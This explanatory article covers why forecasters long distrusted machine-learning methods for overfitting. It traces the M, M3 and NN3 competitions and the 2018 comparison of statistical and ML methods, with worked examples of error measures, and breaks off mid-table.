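# Why Machine-Learning Forecasting Was Distrusted for Overfitting, and What the M5 Competition Changed

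## What does it mean for a forecasting method to overfit?

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its past values, often with the help of other information such as prices or holidays. Shops use it to decide how much to order, and electricity companies use it to decide how much to generate. A forecasting method overfits when it treats random variation in the past data as a pattern, so it fits the past closely but predicts the future badly. For about four decades, researchers who compared methods on business and economic data found that simple ones predicted about as well as complex ones, and they suspected neural networks of fitting noise. But in the M5 competition of 2020, in which thousands of teams forecast the unit sales of the American retailer Walmart, machine-learning methods won.

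### Training data, test data and the forecast horizon

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one thing at regular intervals, such as a product's daily sales in one store. The forecast origin is the last known observation. The forecast horizon is the number of steps after the origin that the forecaster has to predict. A shop that plans its orders four weeks ahead needs a horizon of 28 days.

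Researchers can't check a forecast until the period it covers has passed, so they test forecasting methods on old data. They split the series in two, estimate the model on the earlier part (the training data), and compare its forecasts with the later part (the test data), which they kept out of the model's construction. The accuracy of those forecasts is called post-sample accuracy, as distinct from fit, which is how closely the model matches the training data.

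In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, a checklist of 32 principles, Armstrong (2001) advises against choosing a time-series model because it has the best fit, and adds that forecasters often violate such principles even in academic studies. The software company SAS, in *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), lists selection by fit alone as a common "worst practice".

### From the naive forecast to neural networks

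The naive forecast repeats the last observation for every future period. If a shop sold 97 units this month, the forecast for every coming month is 97. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last seasonal cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure. Neither method has anything to estimate, yet both are surprisingly hard to beat. For a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, the naive forecast is the best possible in theory. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* (Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, 2023) cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no better than the naive forecast.

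Exponential smoothing is only slightly more elaborate. Its simplest form is one line:

F_{t+1} = α × Y_t + (1 − α) × F_t

Y_t is the observation in period t, F_t is the earlier forecast for that period, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that software usually chooses from the past data. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. Every past observation contributes, but its weight is multiplied by 1 − α for each period further back. At α = 0.2, the latest observation has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the next 12.8%. At α = 1, the method becomes the naive forecast. In *Exponential smoothing*, another chapter of their textbook, Kolassa and colleagues report that values up to about 0.2 typically work well for demand, which tends to have a fairly stable level. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing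 parameter.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If a series drifts up or down, the forecaster first replaces it with its differences, the changes from one period to the next, then converts the forecasts back. Both ARIMA and the basic form of exponential smoothing are linear, so doubling every past value doubles the forecast.

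A neural network drops that restriction. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a curve. In forecasting, the inputs are typically the last few observations and the output is the next one. A training algorithm goes through the data many times, adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) describes ARIMA as the linear form of the most popular such network. The number of weights grows quickly as units are added. A small network with five inputs, eleven units in the middle layer and one output has 78 weights, while simple exponential smoothing has two parameters, α and a starting value.

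A regression tree is a chain of yes-or-no rules. Kolassa and colleagues give a monthly example in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*: if the month is July, August or September, forecast 10; otherwise, if it is December or January, forecast 2; otherwise forecast 7. Software grows the tree by repeatedly splitting the training data wherever a split reduces the error most. With enough splits every observation can end up on a branch of its own, and the error on the training data falls to zero. (Gradient boosting, which comes up later, adds together many small trees.)

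### A perfect fit to six numbers

Suppose a shop's monthly sales of some product were 102, 97, 101, 99, 104 and 97, and that these figures reflect only a steady level of about 100 plus random variation. The simplest sensible model is their mean, which is 100. The six observations differ from it by 2, −3, 1, −1, 4 and −3. The squares of these errors add up to 40, so the mean squared error is 40/6, or 6.67. The forecast for the seventh month is 100.

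A fifth-degree polynomial has six adjustable coefficients. Exactly one such curve passes through all six points, and its mean squared error is zero. We can find its seventh value without calculating the coefficients, because its fifth differences are constant. We take the differences between consecutive values, then the differences of those differences, until a single number is left. Then we extend each row by one entry, starting at the bottom.

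| Row | From the six observations | Next entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 102, 97, 101, 99, 104, 97 | 97 − 130 = **−33** |
| First differences | −5, 4, −2, 5, −7 | −7 − 123 = −130 |
| Second differences | 9, −6, 7, −12 | −12 − 111 = −123 |
| Third differences | −15, 13, −19 | −19 − 92 = −111 |
| Fourth differences | 28, −32 | −32 − 60 = −92 |
| Fifth differences | −60 | −60 |

The curve with no past error at all forecasts sales of minus 33 units.

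The table reduces to a single sum, in which the forecast equals 6 × 97 − 15 × 104 + 20 × 99 − 15 × 101 + 6 × 97 − 102. The fourth observation has a weight of 20, so if the shop had sold 100 units that month instead of 99, the forecast would have been −13 instead of −33. The mean would have moved by only a sixth of a unit. If the random variation is independent from month to month, with a standard deviation of σ, then the polynomial's forecast has a standard deviation of about 30σ, and the mean's about 0.4σ. The forecast of −33 was so far off because a curve this flexible amplifies the noise in the data.

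The polynomial's zero error was therefore a sign of overfitting. Even someone who knew the true level exactly would have missed each observation by a few units, because the random part of a series is by definition unpredictable. A model whose past errors are much smaller than the noise must have fitted some of the noise. A polynomial of this kind can also pass through any six numbers, even random ones, so its perfect fit is no evidence that a pattern exists.

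With forecasting software, it is easy to make the same mistake on ordinary business data. SAS's *Using information criteria to select forecasting model (Part 1)* (2016) fits four models to a short sales history. A straight line leaves an error of 15%, a quadratic curve 8% and a cubic curve none. Only the two models with the worst fit, including the straight line, give forecasts that look reasonable.

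The most rigid model is not always best. If sales really had been climbing by five units a month, the mean would have kept missing the climb. Statisticians describe a trade-off between bias, the error of a model too rigid for the real pattern, and variance, the error of a model that changes with the noise in its data. Overfitting is a problem of variance, and it is harder to notice than bias because the model fits past data well and its errors appear only when new data come in.

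### Guards against overfitting

One remedy is to penalize a model for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds twice the number of parameters to a measure of misfit, and the forecaster chooses the model with the lowest total. For models estimated by least squares, the misfit is n × ln(MSE), where n is the number of observations, MSE the mean squared error and ln the natural logarithm. For the six sales figures above, the best straight line has one more parameter than the mean and lowers the MSE from 6.67 to 6.58. This reduces the misfit by 0.08 but adds 2 to the penalty, so the forecaster chooses the mean.

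The AIC assumes that there are many more observations than parameters, and it can fail when there are not. The fifth-degree polynomial has a mean squared error of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the polynomial gets the best possible AIC score, however large the finite penalty for its parameters.

How closely a neural network fits its training data depends on how long it trains as well as on its size, so two networks of identical design can give different forecasts because one trained for longer. Forecasters use early stopping to limit overfitting. They set aside part of the training data, measure the error on that part after each pass through the rest, and stop training when it starts to rise, even though the error on the rest is still falling. Makridakis and colleagues point out that overfitting may begin after a few iterations on one series and after many hundreds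 on another, so no single number of passes suits every series.

Averaging several models also helps. Each model errs partly because it has fitted particular noise in the data, and where the models' errors differ, they partly cancel. A random forest does this with decision trees, growing hundreds of them on random portions of the data and averaging their forecasts. Surprisingly, a weighted average that favors the models that did well in the past often fails to beat a plain one. One explanation that Kolassa and colleagues cite is that estimating the weights adds noise of its own, which means the weights can overfit too.

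The most direct way to guard against overfitting is to test a model on data that come after the data it was trained on. Ordinary cross-validation, which is standard elsewhere in machine learning, splits the data at random into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. With a time series, this usually means using later observations to predict earlier ones. Forecasters therefore prefer rolling-origin evaluation, in which they train the model on data up to some date, record its errors in forecasting the next stretch, then move the date forward and repeat. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) generally recommends this scheme, but not in every case. For short series whose statistical behaviour is stable, random splits are valid and use more of the data, provided that the model uses only past values as inputs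 and leaves no pattern in its errors.

A test on past data can make a forecasting method look too accurate if information from the test period leaks into the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues showed this with a simulated random walk, where no method can truly beat the naive forecast. They tried a method that separates a series into slow and fast movements and forecasts each with its own model. When they redid the separation at every forecast origin, using only past data, the method's root mean squared error was 5.65, against 3.46 for the naive forecast. When they instead separated the whole series once, before splitting it into training and test data, the error fell to 3.12, because the slow movements carried information about the future into the training data.

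### Why forecasting is more exposed than image recognition

Neural networks with millions of weights recognise faces and transcribe speech, and they are rarely dismissed as overfitted, partly because their developers can collect more data. A shop that has sold a product for three years, however, has only 36 monthly observations and must wait to get more. The 3,003 series in the M3 competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000, ranged in length from 14 observations for yearly data to 126 for monthly data.

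Sales data are also noisier than labelled photographs. The label on a photograph is nearly always right, whereas a month's sales mix the underlying demand with weather, one-off events and chance. Sales patterns can also change in a way that the appearance of a cat does not, for example when a competitor opens across the street. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even rolling-origin tests will grossly underestimate future errors if an abrupt break lies ahead and the past contains nothing like it. They also show that machine-learning models have trouble with a series that climbs beyond its past range unless the data are suitably prepared. Regression trees are the clearest case, because their forecasts are averages of values they were trained on.

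Makridakis and colleagues note that chess and Go have fixed rules and no uncertainty, and that image recognition has little noise, which more data reduce further. In competition and investment, by contrast, the rules can change, and forecasts may even alter the outcome. But they class sales of beer, coffee and soft drinks with problems where the environment is stable and the uncertainty measurable, because the choices of many buyers average out. The risk of overfitting therefore depends a good deal on what a series measures and how many buyers' purchases each figure combines.

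Kolassa and colleagues expect that ARIMA or exponential smoothing will give useful forecasts for a single series with several years of monthly data, but that a neural network may give wild ones. The usual solution is to train one model, called a global model, on many series together.

### Two measures of forecast error

Comparing methods over thousands of series requires an error measure that does not depend on units. An average error of ten is excellent for a product that sells a thousand a day and very poor for one that sells two. Two such measures are common in the literature on forecasting competitions. In both formulas, Y_t is the actual value, F_t is the forecast, and h is the number of periods in the horizon, over which the first sum runs.

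The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each miss by the average size of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100% / h) × Σ |Y_t − F_t| / ((|Y_t| + |F_t|) / 2)

Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0% to 200%. Despite the name, it isn't quite symmetric. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%. It is also unreliable near zero. If a shop sells nothing one day, any positive forecast scores 200%, whether of one unit or fifty, and a correct forecast of zero gives zero divided by zero.

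Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected to percentage measures on such grounds and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. In the version that allows for seasons it reads:

MASE = [(1 / h) × Σ |Y_t − F_t|] / [(1 / (n − m)) × Σ |Y_t − Y_{t−m}|]

The numerator is the method's average absolute error over the forecast horizon. The denominator is the average absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on training observations m + 1 through n. The season length m is 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle and 1 for data without seasons, which makes the seasonal naive forecast the same as the plain naive forecast. A MASE of 1 means that the method's errors on the new data were, on average, as large as the naive method's errors on the training data. A MASE above 1 doesn't prove that the method did worse than the naive forecast over the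 same test period, because for non-seasonal data the denominator includes only one-step-ahead errors, and most series are harder to predict a year ahead than a month ahead.

The six sales figures can illustrate both measures. Their month-to-month changes average 4.6 units in absolute value, so MASE divides the forecast errors by 4.6. Suppose sales in the seventh month are 101, and exponential smoothing starts from the first observation with α = 0.2.

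| Method | Forecast | Miss | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 100.4 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.13 |
| Mean | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| Naive | 97 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.87 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | −33 | 134 | 200% | 29.1 |

The first two methods rank in this order only because the month's value happened to be 101. If it had been 99, the mean would have come first. The polynomial's sMAPE is already at its maximum of 200%, so a forecast of −3,300 would have received the same score, but its MASE would have risen to about 739.

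## Why did forecasters trust simple methods and doubt neural networks?

In the 1970s, many statisticians expected the best forecasts of a time series to come from the Box-Jenkins method, which George Box and Gwilym Jenkins had set out in a 1970 book. Before forecasting, the analyst studies a graph of the series and its correlations with its own earlier values, chooses an ARIMA model that could have produced them, estimates the coefficients, and checks that the remaining errors contain no pattern. This took skill, and the method's supporters thought that was unavoidable. In a discussion published in 1974, Jenkins insisted that model building "is best done by the human brain", as quoted in Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*.

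### The 1979 study and its critics

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared methods on 111 time series. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing predicted later data at least as accurately as sophisticated ones. The study also found that the models that fitted the past best did not necessarily forecast best, which contradicted a common belief of the time, as Makridakis and colleagues recalled in 2018.

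Makridakis and Hibon presented their results to the Royal Statistical Society, which printed the discussion with the paper. Hyndman calls parts of it shocking. W. G. Gilchrist was amazed that ARIMA models had done so badly and wondered whether the calculations had started from poor initial values. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, properly applied, could be worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that the fault lay with the analysts, saying that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. On that view, a bad Box-Jenkins forecast shows only that someone picked the wrong model. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory, and they advised Chatfield to read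 some psychology on bias.

### How a special case can beat the general model

Some critics also had an argument from logic. They held that a simple method which is a special case of an ARIMA model could not be more accurate than ARIMA, as Makridakis and colleagues report. For simple exponential smoothing the premise is correct. Let e_t be the forecast error, Y_t − F_t. If we replace F_t by Y_t − e_t in the smoothing formula, we get

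F_{t+1} = Y_t − (1 − α) × e_t

The next observation equals its forecast plus the next error, so

Y_{t+1} − Y_t = e_{t+1} − (1 − α) × e_t

Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA model that predicts the next change in a series from the previous error, using one coefficient. A larger ARIMA model adds past changes and more past errors, each with its own coefficient. If all the added coefficients are zero, the larger model is the same as simple exponential smoothing.

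The larger model therefore fits the training data at least as well. It would also forecast at least as well if somebody supplied the right coefficients. But the forecaster has to estimate them from a short and noisy series, and the expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

No method can remove the noise. The critics' argument covers bias, the error from leaving patterns out, but not variance, the error from estimating coefficients from noisy data.

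The sum is easier with a smaller pair of models. Let Y_t be a product's sales in month t minus their known average, and suppose that Y_{t+1} = φ × Y_t + e_{t+1}, where the errors have variance σ². A fraction φ of this month's deviation from the average then carries over into the next month. The general model estimates φ from n months of data. The special case sets φ to zero and always forecasts the average. Its bias adds φ²σ² / (1 − φ²) to the expected squared error. The general model has almost no bias, but the uncertainty in its estimate of φ adds about σ²/n. With 36 months of data, the two models compare as follows:

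| True φ | Added error if φ is set to zero | Added error if φ is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010σ² | 0.028σ² |
| 0.3 | 0.099σ² | 0.028σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.333σ² | 0.028σ² |

In the first row, sales do carry over a little, so the special case is false, but it still forecasts better. With three years of monthly data, estimating the carry-over improves the forecast only if φ is above about 0.16. With 1,000 observations, that threshold falls to about 0.03. Each further coefficient of this kind adds roughly another σ²/n to the expected squared error, so including six that the series doesn't need raises the error by about a sixth at n = 36.

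This calculation favors the general model because it assumes that φ stays the same. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, say the belief in sophisticated methods rests on two faulty assumptions: that patterns stay constant, and that the best fit gives the best forecast. When the process generating the data changes, a coefficient estimated accurately from the past is wrong for the future. Simple methods tend to lose less accuracy from such changes.

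Chatfield's suspicion about how people applied Box-Jenkins had some basis, though. According to the same 2020 review, better algorithms for choosing the terms of an ARIMA model later made the approach competitive with exponential smoothing, and sometimes better. Part of the trouble in 1979 may well have been how people chose those terms.

### The M and M2 competitions

Makridakis answered the charge of incompetence by having experts in each method produce the forecasts for the M competition. The organisers also raised the number of series from 111 to 1,001. The series came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics, and 617 of them were monthly. The experts forecast 18 periods ahead for monthly data, eight for quarterly and six for yearly. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results.

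Box-Jenkins took its analyst more than an hour per series, so the organisers let three of the more laborious methods run on only every ninth series, 111 in all. Nearly all the other methods ran without human help. On this sample, the average rankings of Box-Jenkins and six other elaborate methods did not differ significantly from that of simple exponential smoothing applied to seasonally adjusted data.

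This overall tie concealed differences between kinds of data. Methods that modelled the trend ranked significantly better than simple smoothing on yearly series, which often have strong trends, but significantly worse on monthly series. Sophisticated methods did best on national economic data, and simple ones did best on data from individual firms. Makridakis and colleagues suggested in 1982 that sophistication helps less the more random the data are, and that some sophisticated methods extend trends too far. Bias and variance can explain the first suggestion, since more noise makes every coefficient harder to estimate but doesn't change the error from ignoring a trend of a given size.

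Which method won also depended on the error measure and the forecast horizon. Simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data was the best method overall by mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value. But it did poorly on mean absolute scaled error (MASE) when Makridakis and colleagues rescored the old competitions for their 2020 review. The finding that has held up best is that a plain average of six methods was more accurate than any of the six alone or an average weighted by their past errors.

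Paul Newbold, who had compared methods on 106 series with Clive Granger in 1974, objected to settling such a complex issue with a single competition, according to the University of Nicosia's page *M1 competition*. Another criticism was that real forecasters have information beyond the numbers, such as news of a strike at a competitor or a coming price rise.

*The M2-competition* (Makridakis, Chatfield and colleagues, 1993) tested that criticism, with the critic of 1979 now a co-author. Five forecasters received 29 series, 23 from four companies and six from the wider economy, and made monthly forecasts 15 months ahead. They could question the companies, and a year later they received the new figures and forecast again. Accuracy differed little or not at all from that in the earlier studies. With only 29 series and five forecasters, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from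 the extra knowledge. Armstrong, commenting on the design of such competitions, thought the forecasters had not really used that knowledge, perhaps because they lacked a systematic way to do so.

According to Hyndman, the M competition shifted forecasting researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to the accuracy of forecasts, and made them wary of overfitting.

### The M3 competition

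Makridakis and Hibon called their next competition, the M3, "a final attempt" to settle the accuracy question. It covered 24 methods and 3,003 series, of which 645 were yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other frequencies, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. The organisers particularly wanted neural networks this time, but only one entry used them. The results appeared in 2000. The table shows sMAPE figures for seven methods, which Makridakis and colleagues reprinted in 2018. The last column is the average over all horizons.

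| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 periods | 18 periods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 8.8 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins | 9.2 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Neural network | 9.0 | 15.5 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.5 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Holt's trend smoothing | 9.0 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| Naive 2 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

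Naive 2 is the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data. Holt's method adds an estimated trend to exponential smoothing and extends it in a straight line. Damped-trend smoothing shrinks the trend at every step. If the estimated trend is two units a month, Holt's method adds 36 units over 18 months, while damped-trend smoothing with a factor of 0.9 a month adds about 15.

Simple exponential smoothing is Holt's method with the trend fixed at zero, so in these scores a special case beats a more general model on real data. One period ahead, the trend helps, and Holt's method scores better, at 9.0 against 9.5. From the third period onward it scores worse, and at 18 periods it has 20.2 against 19.4 for simple smoothing. Variance would produce this pattern, because an error in the estimated slope is multiplied by the number of periods ahead. But damped-trend smoothing, which adds a parameter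 to Holt's method to restrain the trend, beats both. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to overfitting unless we also consider what the parameters do.

The organisers concluded that M3 confirmed the earlier findings. Hyndman is less sure, because neither of the two best methods, Theta and ForecastPro, looked simple. Theta's inventors had described it in a complicated and confusing way, and Hyndman and Billah did not show until 2003 that it amounts to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. ForecastPro, a commercial program, chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models for each series, using rules that are partly secret and not simple.

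The neural network finished in the middle, 1.1 points behind Theta, practically level with Box-Jenkins, and ahead of simple exponential smoothing. A single entry's score, especially a middling one, is weak evidence against a whole class of methods.

### A breakthrough or a passing fad?

Researchers first applied neural networks to forecasting in 1964. Little followed for about twenty years, until backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributes to the error, made the networks practical to train and papers multiplied. In 1993 Chatfield asked in the title of an editorial whether neural networks were a forecasting breakthrough or a passing fad. *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), a review, records the same split between researchers who wanted networks to replace statistical models and others who feared that networks were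 oversold. The survey *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* (1998) found great promise, but also much uncertainty about which design choices affected accuracy.

Much of the doubt was about how the studies were done. In 2018 Makridakis and colleagues noted that hundreds of papers had proposed machine-learning methods for forecasting, and complained of recurring faults. The papers drew conclusions from a few series or even one, often forecast only a single step ahead, and left out any comparison with a standard method. If a paper reports only that a network had an error of 15%, readers can't tell whether the seasonal naive forecast would have done better, with an error of, say, 14%. Such a paper gives no reason to believe that the network is either good or bad.

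Adya and Collopy (1998), in *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?*, judged 48 studies from 1988 to 1994 on how well they were validated and implemented. A study counted as well validated if it compared the network with accepted alternatives, tested it on data it had not been trained on, and used a reasonably large sample of forecasts. It counted as well implemented if it showed that the network had learned its training data, generalized to new data, and gave stable results on different samples.

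Eleven studies met both criteria. Adya and Collopy kept another eleven that were well validated and had favourable results despite flawed implementation, since a badly built network that still outperforms the alternatives is evidence for neural networks. Of these 22 studies, 18 supported neural networks. The selection rule inflates this total because all eleven studies in the second group had positive results by definition. The counts therefore imply that only seven of the eleven fully sound studies were favourable. That is still a majority, and a better result than Makridakis and colleagues suggested when they later summed up the review as "mixed results". However, Adya and Collopy had excluded 26 of the 48 studies, more than half.

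One of the strongest results in favour of neural networks used the M competition's own series. In *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996) trained networks under the competition's ground rules and compared them with six statistical methods, using the forecasts that experts in those methods had submitted. The networks were significantly more accurate across the monthly and quarterly series. However, the outcomes had been available since 1982, and researchers who can look up the answers can unintentionally keep the design that happens to match them. Competition entrants can't do this, which is one reason forecasters gave more weight to a neural network's middling performance in the M3 than to this paper.

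### Good fits and poor forecasts

Forecasters also had a more specific criticism of neural networks, that they overfit, and Chatfield helped to document it. Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, fitted various networks to a classic series, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. They compared the forecasts with those of Box-Jenkins and Holt-Winters, which is exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern. The training algorithm sometimes failed to settle on any set of weights, and sometimes stopped at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve although a much better set existed. Even when a network fitted the past well, it could forecast badly.

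They preferred the Bayesian information criterion to the AIC for choosing between networks. Its penalty per parameter is ln(n), or about 5 for a series of this length, compared with 2 for the AIC, so it leads to smaller networks. One series isn't enough to establish how often networks overfit. The airline data are also unusually regular, with a steady trend and a strong yearly cycle that standard methods capture easily, which left little for a network to fit except noise.

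Sven Crone organised a larger test, the NN3 competition, in 2006 to attract the neural-network researchers who had stayed away from M3. The main task was to forecast 111 monthly industry series from the M3 data 18 months ahead, without knowing what the series were. In *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011) compared the results of 22 methods based on neural networks and related techniques with those of 11 statistical methods.

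None of the 22 beat Theta's sMAPE of 14.89%. The best neural network scored 15.18% and was the only one to beat damped-trend smoothing, which scored 15.90%. Four networks improved on the M3's neural network, which scored 16.81% on these series, so the field had made some progress since then. The ranking again depended on the measure. The best network beat Theta on the median of errors relative to the naive forecast, 0.84 to 0.88, but its MASE of 1.25 was well above Theta's 1.13. This suggests that its typical forecast was good but some were far off.

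Entrants knew that variance was a problem and tried to reduce it. One award-winning entry, described in *MLP ensembles improve long term prediction accuracy over single networks* (2011), used the median forecast of 15 networks trained for each series, so that a single network's extreme forecast would have little effect.

Hyndman reads the NN3 result as support for the general view among forecasters that most time series are too short for neural networks. The longest series in the competition had 126 observations, and even the small network described in the previous section has 78 weights to estimate. A 2018 test on 1,045 of the M3's monthly series again favoured statistical methods. Hyndman's explanation would not apply, however, to a network with far more observations to learn from. By 2020 he and his co-authors were listing the poor reputation of neural networks among the older conclusions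 that later evidence had overturned, at least where enormous collections of data are available.

### Opacity and the case against complexity

Forecasters could also distrust a network that forecast well. A planner who uses exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 can say what the number means and why next month's forecast went up. The individual weights of a neural network have no such meaning. A planner who doesn't know what a forecast depends on can't tell whether a new competitor or a change in prices has made it worthless. Faraway and Chatfield warned against applying networks blindly as a "black box" and wanted analysts to use ordinary statistical modelling skills to choose the inputs. They also plotted how a network's forecast responded as its inputs varied, which makes the network less opaque, though only for a few inputs at a time.

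Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong made a general case against complexity in *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015). They considered a forecasting procedure complex unless its users could easily understand the method, how it represents existing knowledge, the relationships in its models, and how models, forecasts and decisions connect. They collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. They suspected that complex methods stayed popular because journals reward them and clients find incomprehensible work reassuring. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) quotes their conclusion that "complexity harms accuracy" whatever the type of method.

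This definition doesn't explain forecast error well, because whether users understand a method depends partly on how well someone has explained it. By Green and Armstrong's test, Theta was complex when it won the M3 in 2000 and became much simpler in 2003, when Hyndman and Billah worked out what it did, yet its forecasts had not changed. Variance, unlike opacity, directly reduces accuracy, and in the calculation with φ it added about σ²/n to the expected squared error for each coefficient. That increase is large for a series of 36 months and close to zero for a model that can learn from a million observations. The 27% figure averages the comparisons researchers had made by 2015, so it can't support a rule for every method and every amount of data.

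## What did the 2018 test of ten machine-learning methods show?

The 2018 test began with a paper about share prices, *Forecasting stochastic neural network based on financial empirical mode decomposition* (Wang and Wang, 2017). It combined a neural network with a technique that separates a series into fast and slow movements, and reported more accurate one-step-ahead forecasts of stock indices than traditional models gave. Makridakis and colleagues thought the results looked too good, because share prices are close to random walks, for which hardly anything beats the naive forecast. They asked the corresponding author, then the journal's editor, then the other author for the details they needed to repeat the work, but never got them. The simulation by Hewamalage and colleagues showed that separating a whole series before splitting off the test data can leak information about the future into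 the forecasts, but Makridakis and colleagues could not check whether that had happened in this paper.

They decided to run a large comparison of their own, building on an existing one. In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues (2010) had tested eight machine-learning methods on the 1,045 monthly series of the M3 competition with more than 80 observations. They held back the last 18 months of each series and forecast them one step ahead. The multilayer perceptron, the standard small neural network described earlier, came first, with a best sMAPE of 8.34%. But the comparison included no statistical method, so nobody could tell whether 8.34% was good.

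Ahmed and colleagues also reviewed earlier comparisons of neural networks with linear methods. They called the outcome "somewhat mixed", but added that networks had tended to do better overall. Makridakis and colleagues quoted only the first half of that sentence.

### Eighteen methods on 1,045 series

Makridakis and colleagues kept the series and the eight machine-learning methods, and added two more neural networks and eight statistical methods. The statistical methods were Naive 2, simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method, damped-trend smoothing, Comb (the average of those three smoothing methods), Theta, ARIMA with automatically selected terms, and ETS, an automatic selection among exponential smoothing models.

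The machine-learning methods included the multilayer perceptron and a Bayesian version of it that favours small weights and therefore smoother curves. The simple recurrent network feeds its previous state back in as an input, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control what it keeps. Nearest-neighbour regression averages what followed the past situations most like the present one. Kernel regression averages over all past situations, giving the most similar ones the most weight. A radial basis function network (RBF) adds up bell-shaped curves centred on different past situations. Support vector regression and Gaussian processes both fit curves while discouraging complicated ones, and CART is a single regression tree.

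Before training the machine-learning methods, Makridakis and colleagues rescaled each series with a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out the size of the fluctuations, and removed any seasonal pattern and trend. They had tried ten versions of this preparation on the perceptron, picked the one with the lowest MASE on the 18 held-back months, and applied it to the other nine methods. Choosing the version on the test data probably made the perceptron look slightly more accurate than it was. Using the same version for the other methods may have made them less accurate, since the best preparation for one method may not suit another. The choice of preparation can matter a lot. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the perceptron on month-to-month changes instead of levels, its error roughly doubled, from 8.6% to 17.9%.

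The perceptron's sMAPE would have been 7.96% instead of 8.39% if Makridakis and colleagues had left the trend in the data. That error is still higher than that of every statistical method except Naive 2.

### Results one month and 18 months ahead

The table shows the results for forecasts one month ahead. Fit error measures how far a method's predictions were from the training data, and computing time is a multiple of the time the naive forecast takes.

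| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Fit error (%) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12 | 0.47 | 2.30 | 36 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.47 | 2.59 | 47 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 7.19 | 0.48 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Comb | 7.20 | 0.48 | 2.32 | 7 |
| Theta | 7.23 | 0.48 | 2.36 | 6 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25 | 0.49 | 2.38 | 2 |
| Holt's trend smoothing | 7.32 | 0.48 | 2.35 | 2 |
| *Bayesian neural network* | 8.17 | 0.53 | 2.11 | 47 |
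| *Multilayer perceptron* | 8.39 | 0.55 | 2.11 | 83 |
| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 3.66 | 1 |
| *Support vector regression* | 8.88 | 0.61 | 2.11 | 10 |
| *Gaussian process* | 9.14 | 0.62 | 2.09 | 29 |
| *Simple recurrent network* | 9.48 | 0.54 | 1.98 | 23 |
| *Kernel regression* | 9.49 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 389 |
| *RBF* | 9.57 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 146 |
| *CART* | 10.28 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 9 |
| *Nearest neighbours* | 11.49 | 0.80 | 3.30 | 12 |
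| *LSTM* | 11.67 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 49 |

Seven of the eight statistical methods finished within 0.2 points of each other, and all seven beat every machine-learning method. Makridakis and colleagues write that even Naive 2 was more accurate than half of the machine-learning methods, but by their own sMAPE figures it beat eight of the ten.

For forecasts up to 18 months ahead, the 2018 test included only the two best machine-learning methods, with three approaches to producing the forecasts. The iterative approach forecasts one month, treats that forecast as an observation when forecasting the next month, and repeats. The direct approach uses one network with 18 outputs, one for each month. The third trains 18 separate networks.

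| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Average sMAPE (%) | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
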